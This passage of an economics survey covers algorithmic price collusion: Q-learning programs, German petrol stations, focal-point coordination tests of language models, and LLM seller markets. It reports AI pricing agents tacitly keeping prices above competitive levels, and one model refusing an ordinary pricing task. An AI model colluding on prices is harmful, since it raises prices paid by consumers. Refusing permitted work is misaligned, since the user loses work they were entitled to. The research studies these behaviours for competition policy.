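Joint training is a long rehearsal for the Q-learning sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes their experimentation as a kind of costless "pre-game". Similarly, groups of four in Fonseca and Normann's experiment kept prices high without talking, after an earlier conversation. Giving the programs new partners is like bringing together four people who each had that conversation in a different group. But people could at least remember that the plan was to charge 100, whereas a Q-table holds no general plan, only a preferred price for each combination of past prices.

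Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether programs that had sustained high prices with their training partners could also do so with a scripted seller whose strategy was much simpler. The seller followed a trigger strategy, opening at a high price and competing permanently once undercut. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it.

### High prices that survive a new partner

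Eschenbaum and colleagues then removed most of the information that the programs had overfitted to. Each program could see only its own last price, which cut the table from 400 situations to 20. Training still produced a high collusion index at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. This time the index stayed almost the same when the programs were matched with strangers. Letting them continue to learn lowered their profits.

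They conclude that separately trained programs could collude if firms coordinated on how to design them. It might be enough for specialists across an industry to agree on what information a pricing program should use, even if firms did not share a program or a price.

The result shows that high prices can survive a change of partner, but these sellers' behavior is much closer to matching habits than to a scheme of reward and punishment. After training, a program that sees only its own last price cannot respond to a rival's price cut.

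Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, give a reason to doubt that firms would choose to ignore rivals' prices. The sellers in their model estimate demand from noisy sales data and either include rivals' prices in the estimate or leave them out. If all sellers leave them out, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels when experimentation fades too quickly, but they converge to the competitive price when it persists. In a mixed market, prices also become competitive, and the sellers who include rivals' prices earn strictly more. Each seller therefore does best by including them, whatever the others do. These sellers use regression instead of Q-tables and face linear demand, so the theorem does not contradict Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulations. It suggests that, without an agreement, firms would find it difficult to maintain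 a common design that ignores rivals.

### A learned threat or a failure to learn?

Researchers also disagree about what the original pairs had learned. They call collusion genuine when the threat of punishment sustains it, and spurious when programs charge high prices because they have not learned that cutting them would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier work has linked to spurious collusion: programs experiment little, they update only their estimate for the price they chose, and they often choose the same price at the same time.

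Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed the outcomes, which they called "seemingly collusive", to a lack of experimentation. Calvano and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their index tended to be highest when programs experimented a lot and learned slowly. More experimentation also made it more common for both programs to play a best response.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed the update so that their programs also calculated what each unchosen price would have earned and updated those cells too. In the two-price example, a program that had just earned 0.34 at the monopoly price would immediately learn that 1.47 would have earned 0.37. Prices then fell to the competitive level. However, these programs ignored future profits, so punishment could not have deterred them from undercutting in any case. A real seller would also need a model of demand to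 calculate what other prices would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly attributes the high prices of Q-learning without memory to statistical mistakes that arise because each seller sees the profit only from the price it chose.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, questioned the forced price cut as evidence. Working through a market with only two allowed prices, they showed that a drop in price followed by a recovery can also come from strategies that are not collusive. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers in these simulations use the same program, start at the same moment and have the same settings and list of prices. Such close alignment, it argues, suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, tested part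 of this objection by giving the sellers different learning settings. They found that it then became difficult to reach an outcome in which every seller earned more than the competitive profit.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the forced price cut and then investigated why the programs responded as they did. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs would return to the same prices from any starting point, so researchers can learn little about an undercut from the recovery that follows it.

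That alone doesn't rule out a punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 per cent of their pairs return to their long-run prices from any starting prices. They saw this as useful because programs that experiment keep disrupting their own cooperation and must be able to restart it. A scheme can also punish every departure from the agreed price, including an increase, although people rarely seem to punish increases.

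A more telling test is whether a seller could gain by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But they also calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed table, allowing for many price changes in a row. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

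Calvano and colleagues had found that each program was playing a best response to the other in about half of their runs, and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the older calculation considered only a one-round price change followed by a return to the learned strategy, which would miss longer plans. The two studies also trained their programs differently, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to establish its size. If the gain is near 10 per cent, the threat of punishment deters only simple deviations, and a firm that installed better software could profit at the expense of a rival that did not.

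Supporters of the original result have answered some of these objections with other methods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick trained sellers with soft actor-critic, a neural-network method in which the profit from one price also affects the estimates for similar prices. Pairs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds instead of about a million. In 36 per cent of the tests, punishment made a one-round deviation unprofitable, and in the rest the possible gain was usually only hundredths of a per cent. This makes it less likely that high prices depend on updating one cell at a time. But at one round per hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years, and a test of one-round deviations can miss the longer plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

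*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* addresses the objection about alignment. Its programs experiment independently, yet their prices become correlated as each re-estimates demand, without exact synchronisation or special settings. Grondin and colleagues also recovered high prices when they gave one seller a more complex program that learned to model its rivals and pursued a second objective besides its own profit. High prices therefore do not always require identical learners, but neither result is evidence for the punishment scheme that Calvano and colleagues described.

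The dispute matters less than it might seem for separately trained sellers, because both accounts are consistent with the fall in prices after rematching. If the pairs had learned genuine threats, a stranger had not learned to respond to them. If they had failed to discover profitable price cuts, a stranger's prices put them in situations their learned behavior did not suit.

### Petrol stations in Germany

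The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations where the frequency of price changes, the size of those changes and the speed of reaction to rivals all shifted abruptly at about the same time. Stations that adopt software may already differ from others, so the researchers also used brand-level adoption decisions to isolate the software's effect.

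Bichler and colleagues report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted pricing software but did not change significantly when only one did. Adopters without a local rival saw no increase either. Grondin and colleagues caution that firms may have introduced better pricing models at the same time as learning programs, which would mix the two effects. But better pricing alone should also have helped stations that adopted alone or had no rival, so the pattern suggests that the software changed how stations competed.

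Margins also rose gradually, over a couple of years. At one price change an hour, Q-learning would need more than a century to complete a million rounds, so the stations must have been using something that learned faster or started with more knowledge.

Researchers cannot tell from station prices which company supplied the software. Two neighbouring stations may have bought the same product, which would make their market closer to self-play than to cross-play. Grondin and colleagues note that a pretrained program from a shared supplier could restore the high prices that differently configured programs have difficulty reaching. They also note that the US Federal Trade Commission has argued that existing law already covers this. If the stations used different products, the programs had years to adapt to each other. The German data therefore cannot show whether separately trained systems coordinate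 when they first meet.

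## Picking the same option as a stranger in a single try

The Q-learning programs that failed to coordinate with strangers had only the rules of the market in common. Language models from different developers were trained on much of the same text, so two of them might choose the same price in the first round, before seeing each other's choices. Researchers test this separately by removing the prices and the competition and checking only whether two players name the same thing.

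### A number from 1 to 100

The economist Thomas Schelling made problems of this kind famous in 1960. Two people who cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Each of the hundred matches is a Nash equilibrium, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one, and two people choosing at random would have a 1% chance of matching. But Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. These numbers are focal points because they are the ends and the middle of the range, and each player can expect the other to notice that.

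People trying to pick a random number do nearly the opposite. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites an online survey of 200,000 people, who favoured numbers such as 7, 37 and 73 and chose multiples of ten least often.

Language models also pick some numbers more often than others. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open-weight models give to each number when the user asks for a random one. Instruction-tuned models almost never returned the first or last number of the range, and they avoided multiples of ten. In one set-up, Google's Gemma 3 4B put practically all of its probability on 17 when the range ended at 30, so two copies of it would almost always match.

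Different models share a favourite number only when the range is short. Between 1 and 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format, so two combinations drawn at random would both favour 7 about 72 per cent of the time. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 42, but it led in no more than about four combinations out of ten. Lee's pricing tests allowed 501 prices, which is closer to the longer range, and Claude and Gemini opened at different round prices.

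Broader but disputed evidence suggests that models from different developers answer alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and leaves open whether the effect is real. Similar wording would not help in a matching game anyway, because only identical choices count.

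### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement with the coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If n players choose and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose ten people choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Six choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime, and Sunday night and Wednesday evening get one each. Of the 90 ordered pairs of people, 32 (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) chose the same option, so the index is 0.36. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, here five, which gives 1.78. Random choice scores about 1 on the normalised index however many options there are, and complete agreement among five options scores 5.

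### People in Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used questions like this one to find out how people match their choices. Around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 questions in each city under three instructions. Under "pick", they simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to predict what another participant would choose. Under "coordinate", both members of a pair tried to choose the same option.

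The experiments compared two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player asks which option the other person would be drawn to without much thought, and chooses that. In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would work best for the pair if both followed it. The two can lead to different answers, as in a Nottingham question with the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Team reasoning predicts Ontario, because it is the only option outside the United States and a pair could reliably match if both looked for the odd one out. People mostly chose Florida, the option most people would think of first, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

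The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The average scores may explain the difference. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, so they seem to have done something more than predict each other's inclinations. In Nottingham, the two scores were much closer, at 1.98 and 2.18.

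### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues put these questions to more than 20 language models. For "guess" and "coordinate", they told each model that its partner was another language model. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from 2024 or 2025: three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, two of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

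As a group, the seven models agreed more than people did under "pick", but their lead shrank under the other two instructions. They agreed about as much as people in Amsterdam and clearly less than people in Nottingham. Models from the same family agreed more with each other than the whole group did. The table gives the average normalised index for the Llama and Qwen families, with the ordinary prompt and with a "culture" prompt that named the city.

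| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
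| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models agreed almost as much when they had no reason to match as when they were trying to. Changing the task from "pick" to "coordinate" raised the score by 0.98 for people in Nottingham, 0.29 for the Llama models and 0.15 for the Qwen models. Most of the models' agreement looks like shared habit, whereas people have varied tastes and set them aside when they need to match.

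The family scores also overstate how well separate models match. Aharon and colleagues pooled all the runs of a family before calculating the index, so about half of the pairs in the Qwen pool consist of one model and itself, whereas every human pair consists of two different people. If each of the two Qwen models always repeated one answer, and their answers differed, a five-option question would still score about 2.5, more than the Qwen models scored in Nottingham with the ordinary prompt. For two shops with different assistants, the useful figure would count only pairs of different models. The mixed group of seven comes closer to this, since only about one pair in seven would consist of a model and itself.

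### Where the models missed the obvious answer

The models fell furthest behind people on three Nottingham questions. On the question about days and times, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the question about places, the models tended to choose whichever option came first. The third question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People chose money and scored 4.33 when coordinating. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when merely picking.

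Choosing the first option is a reliable way to match a stranger only if both players see the list in the same order. If each sees five options in its own random order, two players who always choose the first will match one time in five, the same rate as if they chose at random.

Aharon and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that the higher settings did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes worsened it. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option. Longer reasoning can also turn up distinctions that a partner is unlikely to consider. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the culture prompt named Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B at its high setting often chose 1978, the year the football club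 Nottingham Forest won the league.

On most questions, though, the culture prompt helped. For "coordinate", it told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham. The models then chose Saturday night nearly every time, and their score on that question rose to 4.74. On average, they scored at least as well as people in both cities. The prompt did not help with the question about places. A different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, led the models to choose Ontario, and they scored 2.86 when coordinating. People agreed about equally well on that question, scoring 2.88, but they chose Florida.

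When Aharon and colleagues mixed the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B, agreement under "coordinate" in Nottingham fell by 0.87 compared with people alone, but by only 0.49 with the culture prompt, so the prompt closed some of the gap between the model's focal points and people's. It also gave both players the same hint about each other, and two shop owners who have never spoken would have no obvious way to arrange that.

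### When the players want different matches

In all of these questions, players earn the same amount whichever option they match on. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* notes that labels that stand out have worked very well in such games, but that the players rank the outcomes the same way. Sellers with different costs rank their possible outcomes differently.

In the Bargaining Table, a game from *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance* (Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer, 2020), players have to coordinate even though their interests conflict. Two players, Blue and Orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several disks. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player earns its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. With five disks, there are 32 ways to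 agree, and all of them are equilibria.

In the first game, the disks are worth 12 points in total. If both players assign each disk to whoever is closer, Blue and Orange earn 6 each. If Blue claims every disk while Orange still follows the distances, Blue gets its own 6 points but loses 1.2 on the contested disks. If both claim every disk, each loses 2.4. Distance is therefore a useful focal point, and a player gains nothing by departing from it alone. But Blue can raise its expected score by claiming any disk that Orange has more than a one-in-seven chance of conceding.

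Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B play ten of these games against the recorded choices of students. The table compares its total points with those from other ways of playing Blue.

| Who or what plays Blue | Blue's points | Points of the students playing Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Rule: give each disk to the closer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
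| Rule: claim every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The model played much like the rule based on distance, and both sides did better than when students played each other. The model could have earned more by claiming everything, because the students conceded often enough. Students also earned far more when playing with GPT-oss-120B than with the smaller GPT-oss-20B, but a higher reasoning setting again did not help. These games were all played with people, so they don't show how two models from different developers would divide the board.

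### A thousand agents who could see each other

Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, described what sounds like the same ability on a much larger scale. In the experiment, up to 1,000 AI agents converged on one of two meaningless options without being rewarded for agreeing or told to agree. The primary paper is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 with "via majority following" added to the title (AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*).

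Half the agents started with one option and half with the other. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. All the agents in a group were copies of one model and had no memory of earlier rounds.

De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models followed the majority according to a single formula. If m is the share of agents choosing an option minus the share choosing the other, the chance that the next agent chooses it is

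P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. With 50 agents split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 joins the larger side 60 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 3.75, the value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, does so 82 per cent of the time. A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

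De Marzo and colleagues also designed the experiment to exclude focal points. Because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No", the researchers named the options k and z and kept swapping the names at random. Two agents choosing once between such options, without seeing anyone else's choice, would match about half the time. The thousand agents agreed because they could watch and follow each other, as the long-running pairs of human sellers did when they began to match each other's output.

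Following the majority is also harder when agents have preferences of their own. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), players in a network had to agree on one colour but preferred different ones. Most open-source models reached agreement less often than people did, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed the majority more strictly and stuck to its own preference less.

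### What a shared starting point is worth

If the two hardware-store assistants both see $1.90 as the obvious price and start there, each earns about 0.34 a round in the logit market. If one then cuts its price to $1.65, it earns 0.40 and its rival earns 0.21. In Schelling's number game, a player who abandons the match loses the prize, and on the Bargaining Table, a player who departs from an agreed division is penalized. But a seller who undercuts a matching high price earns more until the rival responds, so seeing the same price as obvious can bring two sellers to that price but cannot keep them there.

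A starting point can still matter a lot, as it did in Fonseca and Normann's experiment for the groups of four that had talked beforehand. But people can also make promises in a conversation, which they can't do with a prominent number alone.

Models differ far more in whether they resist a temptation such as undercutting than in whether they can settle on the same option as another player. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including games between models from different developers. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated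 more than half the time in the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

These cooperation rates do not directly predict prices. GPT-5 Nano cooperated least of all the models, yet in Lee's tests, markets made up entirely of GPT-5 Nano charged more than the monopoly price on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model chooses between two options with stated payoffs, while a seller must work out for itself which prices amount to cooperation and which to betrayal.

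## Markets made of copies of one language model

The simplest market for testing language models as sellers uses copies of one model for all the sellers. The copies keep separate records and cannot read each other's reasoning, but they share every habit they acquired in training. This form of self-play can show whether a model coordinates with copies of itself, and how much that depends on patience, on what each seller can see and on the number of sellers. The results cannot show how the model would fare with a different model.

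### The first test and its reruns

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first had five models set prices without a rival. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price every time. Claude 2.1 refused to finish the task in two of its three runs, in one case citing an unwillingness to "manipulate prices". They then put two copies of GPT-4 into the logit market for 300 rounds.

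In each round, a seller's prompt contained its goal, its unit cost, a warning not to charge above a certain ceiling, and a record of the last 100 rounds. The record showed both sellers' prices but only that seller's own sales and profit. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a computer program. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so each seller also wrote two notes, one with plans and one with insights, for its next prompt. In the test without a rival, 6 of 12 runs reached the monopoly price when Fish and colleagues deleted the notes between rounds, compared with 12 of 12 when the model kept them.

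Fish and colleagues worded the goal in two ways, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they also told the seller to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. They ran each version 21 times and reported results for the last 50 rounds.

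Prices ended above the competitive benchmark with both wordings. With the second, they averaged 1.69, a price index of 0.48. With the first, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The second wording's remark about selling more seems to have changed what the sellers focused on. It didn't add new information, since sellers with the first wording agreed with it when asked.

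For comparison, Horstmann's human pairs had a price index of 0.83. The GPT-4 experiment attracted attention mainly because the model reached high prices in 300 rounds, while Q-learning programs need about a million. A firm could plausibly use a seller that learns this fast.

The result for the first wording has held up in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which charged an average price of 1.79, for a price index of 0.70. The collusion index was only 0.43, although two sellers who both charged 1.79 would score 0.89, so some sellers must have charged far too much or priced quite differently from their rivals.

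The evidence that the second wording produces high prices is weaker. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the seven runs of each that used the standard cost of 1, the average price was 1.73 with the first wording and 1.40 with the second, which is below the competitive price. High prices are therefore common in self-play but don't always appear, and one sentence in the instructions can determine whether they do.

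### Price wars in the models' plans

GPT-4's output included plans with written reasons as well as prices, so researchers can look for the threat of retaliation in both. Of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected from the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 came from sellers given the first prompt wording.

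To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 such choices, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because the price rose in one case and fell in the other. The plans therefore influence prices, though the effect in a single round is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

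Whether the sellers actually punished price cuts is less clear. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both prices in the previous round:

p_i(t) = constant + γ × p_i(t − 1) + λ × p_j(t − 1).

With the first wording, γ was 0.48 and λ was 0.10, so if the rival cut its price by 0.10, the seller charged about 0.01 less in the next round. If the cut was permanent, the seller's price eventually fell by λ/(1 − γ) times the cut, or about 0.02. With the second wording, it eventually fell by only 0.003.

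Fish and colleagues regard this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is too weak to deter a small price cut. When both sellers charge 1.80, a permanent cut of 0.10 stays profitable unless the rival eventually lowers its own price by roughly 0.06. The sellers warned of retaliation in their written plans, but on average their rivals hardly retaliated. Rivals might have reacted more strongly to large cuts, but an average over mostly small price changes would hide this.

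Garra made the same estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1 and found γ of 0.92 and λ of 0.08 with the first wording. Those sellers reacted slowly but would eventually have matched about 95 per cent of a lasting price cut, enough to make the cut unprofitable. The 95 per cent figure is fragile because it is the ratio of two small numbers and because, as Garra notes, prices had largely settled by the rounds in question. The two models may have kept prices high in different ways.

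### When the two sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues used the same market to test which differences between sellers undermine coordination. Their main seller was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They told the model the number of sellers, the cost and a discount factor, but not the demand formula. They also gave it up to 100 rounds of history and its own latest strategy.

Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest one for 100 consecutive rounds. This rule detects agreement on a price, whether high or low. In the table, "patient" sellers have a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" sellers have one of 0. Sellers are patient unless marked otherwise.

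| The two sellers | Average price | Rise over competitive price | Price index | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
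| Language model with a finished Q-learning program | 1.51 (lowest) | 2% | 0.07 | no agreement |
| Language model with a Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 (lowest) | 8% | 0.24 | no agreement |

Two patient copies came close to the human pairs' price index of 0.83. They started to agree after about 95 rounds, which is around when pairs of people turn towards high prices in long experiments. But these runs stopped once agreement had lasted 100 rounds, so we cannot tell from them whether it would have lasted another thousand.

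The price of 1.80 could also arise without coordination. In a separate check, Keppo and colleagues made the same model the only seller, and its price settled at 1.82, close to the best price for a lone seller in this market, 1.80. Two copies that each ignored the other would therefore charge almost the same price as the patient pairs did. However, short-sighted pairs, which were instructed to consider only the present, charged 1.47, so the model's pricing did take its rival into account under those instructions.

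The results for equally patient or equally short-sighted pairs match the theory, but the mixed pair is harder to interpret. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. A price of about 1.55 would have maximized the short-sighted seller's immediate profit, so it did not fully exploit its rival, though it still earned more.

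Fish and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 less patient by telling it that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that statement. They contrast this with a 1993 laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted, in which people colluded less when future profit counted for less. The two language-model results can be reconciled, because two sellers in this market need a discount factor of only 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price. A seller who prefers early profit can still be far more patient than that, whereas a seller with a discount factor of 0 places no value on future profit.

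Hiding prices from one seller cut the index from 0.73 to 0.23, as the human experiments predicted. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller that couldn't see prices stayed at 1.60. The other tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55, close to its most profitable reply. Prices in that run were lower more because the second seller learned to exploit a rival that never changed its price than because cheating went undetected. The study didn't test hiding prices from both sellers.

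A larger model paired with a smaller one reached nearly the same price as two large ones but took more than twice as long. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that set the price level and the smaller one as its follower. Their evidence is mainly the text and prices of one run, in which the larger model's text includes 97 mentions of avoiding price wars before round 345. Both models are DeepSeek adaptations of Qwen 2.5, so they differ in size but much less in background than two models from different developers would.

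Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs in pairs and then matched them with the language model. The programs and the model failed to coordinate, which Keppo and colleagues attribute to signals that a Q-learning program cannot interpret. Poor training is at least as likely an explanation. The programs' experimentation faded a thousand times faster than in the work of Calvano and colleagues, so each program made only about 250 random choices in the whole of training. Q-learning programs also lose most of their high prices when they meet Q-learning programs trained in other pairs, so the language model may not have been the problem.

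The figures for these two conditions are low partly because, when a run did not reach agreement, Keppo and colleagues recorded only the lowest price in round 1,000. If one seller charged 1.51 and the other 1.70, the recorded price would be 1.51.

In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, two patient copies charged an average price of 2.31, a patient and a short-sighted copy 2.00, and a pair in which one copy could not see prices 2.09. Keppo and colleagues conclude from the lower prices of the unequal pairs that differences weaken collusion here too, but all three averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index was 0.14 for the identical pair, compared with 0.96 and 0.83 for the two unequal pairs. The identical copies charged so much that they lost most of the available profit, and differences between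 the sellers brought prices closer to the level that maximizes joint profit.

The experiments with people give no prediction for sellers who differ only in how they decide. Fish and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave one copy of GPT-4 the first wording and the other copy the second. Over 21 runs, both sellers charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the first wording charged more than its rival and earned less. It did adapt, charging less than it did against a seller with the same wording, but not enough to stop its rival from profiting at its expense.

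Fish and colleagues also gave one seller a better product, with a quality of 2.75 instead of 2, in 12 runs for each prompt wording. Both sellers still charged and earned more than at the competitive benchmark, and the seller with the better product charged the higher price. This shows that coordination can persist when sellers are unequal. Coordination between people often persisted under inequality too, though it was weaker. Testing whether the models' coordination also weakened would require recalculating the coordination index for the unequal market.

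### Three, four and five copies

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient copies, ten runs of each. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 22 per cent for two copies. They conclude that collusion becomes slower and less stable with more sellers and fails to emerge with five.

These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.31 with five, so the correct comparison, which uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, gives rather different results. The last column gives Horstmann's results for people in price markets.

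| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise over the right benchmark | Price index | Price index, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest) | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 | not run |

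Three copies charged the full monopoly price. Four copies priced as far above their competitive price, in percentage terms, as two copies did above theirs. Five copies priced at least 15 per cent above their competitive price, a larger gap than in the pair with one short-sighted seller, where Keppo and colleagues describe collusion as "medium". The average for five copies is higher than 15 per cent, because none of those runs reached agreement and the figure again uses only the lowest price in round 1,000.

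The test for agreement is also harder to pass in a larger market, because it compares the highest price with the lowest. If sellers' prices fluctuated independently and by the same amount, the expected gap would be about twice as wide with five sellers as with two. This could explain some of the delay that Keppo and colleagues observed. Their four-seller markets took 542 rounds to meet the test, and in the run they describe, prices kept moving between about 1.55 and 1.65 after the sellers had apparently settled.

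With the right benchmarks, the number effect still appears from three sellers upward. The price falls along with the index, so the sellers are not simply charging the same amount in every market. The differences are also large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 on the price index. Horstmann's human groups varied by about 0.3. For four sellers, the model's index is almost identical to people's, though different instructions could easily have made it higher or lower.

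Adding a third copy raised the price from 1.80 to 2.00, contrary to the prediction from human experiments, where a third seller lowers it. The monopoly price for three sellers is 2.00, a round number. One seller justified staying at $2.00 partly because its competitors charged the same. The three copies may have found the best joint price because it was also the most obvious one, much as Horstmann's participants may have benefited from a monopoly choice in the middle of their scale. Multiplying all amounts by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues did in some runs, would test this, since the monopoly price would then be 6.40.

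Other models do follow the human pattern when the number of sellers rises from two to three. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested eight models in the same logit market for 300 rounds, with either two or three copies of one model as the sellers. Four models had a positive collusion index with two sellers, and all four scored lower with three.

| Seller | Collusion index, 2 sellers | Collusion index, 3 sellers |
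|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
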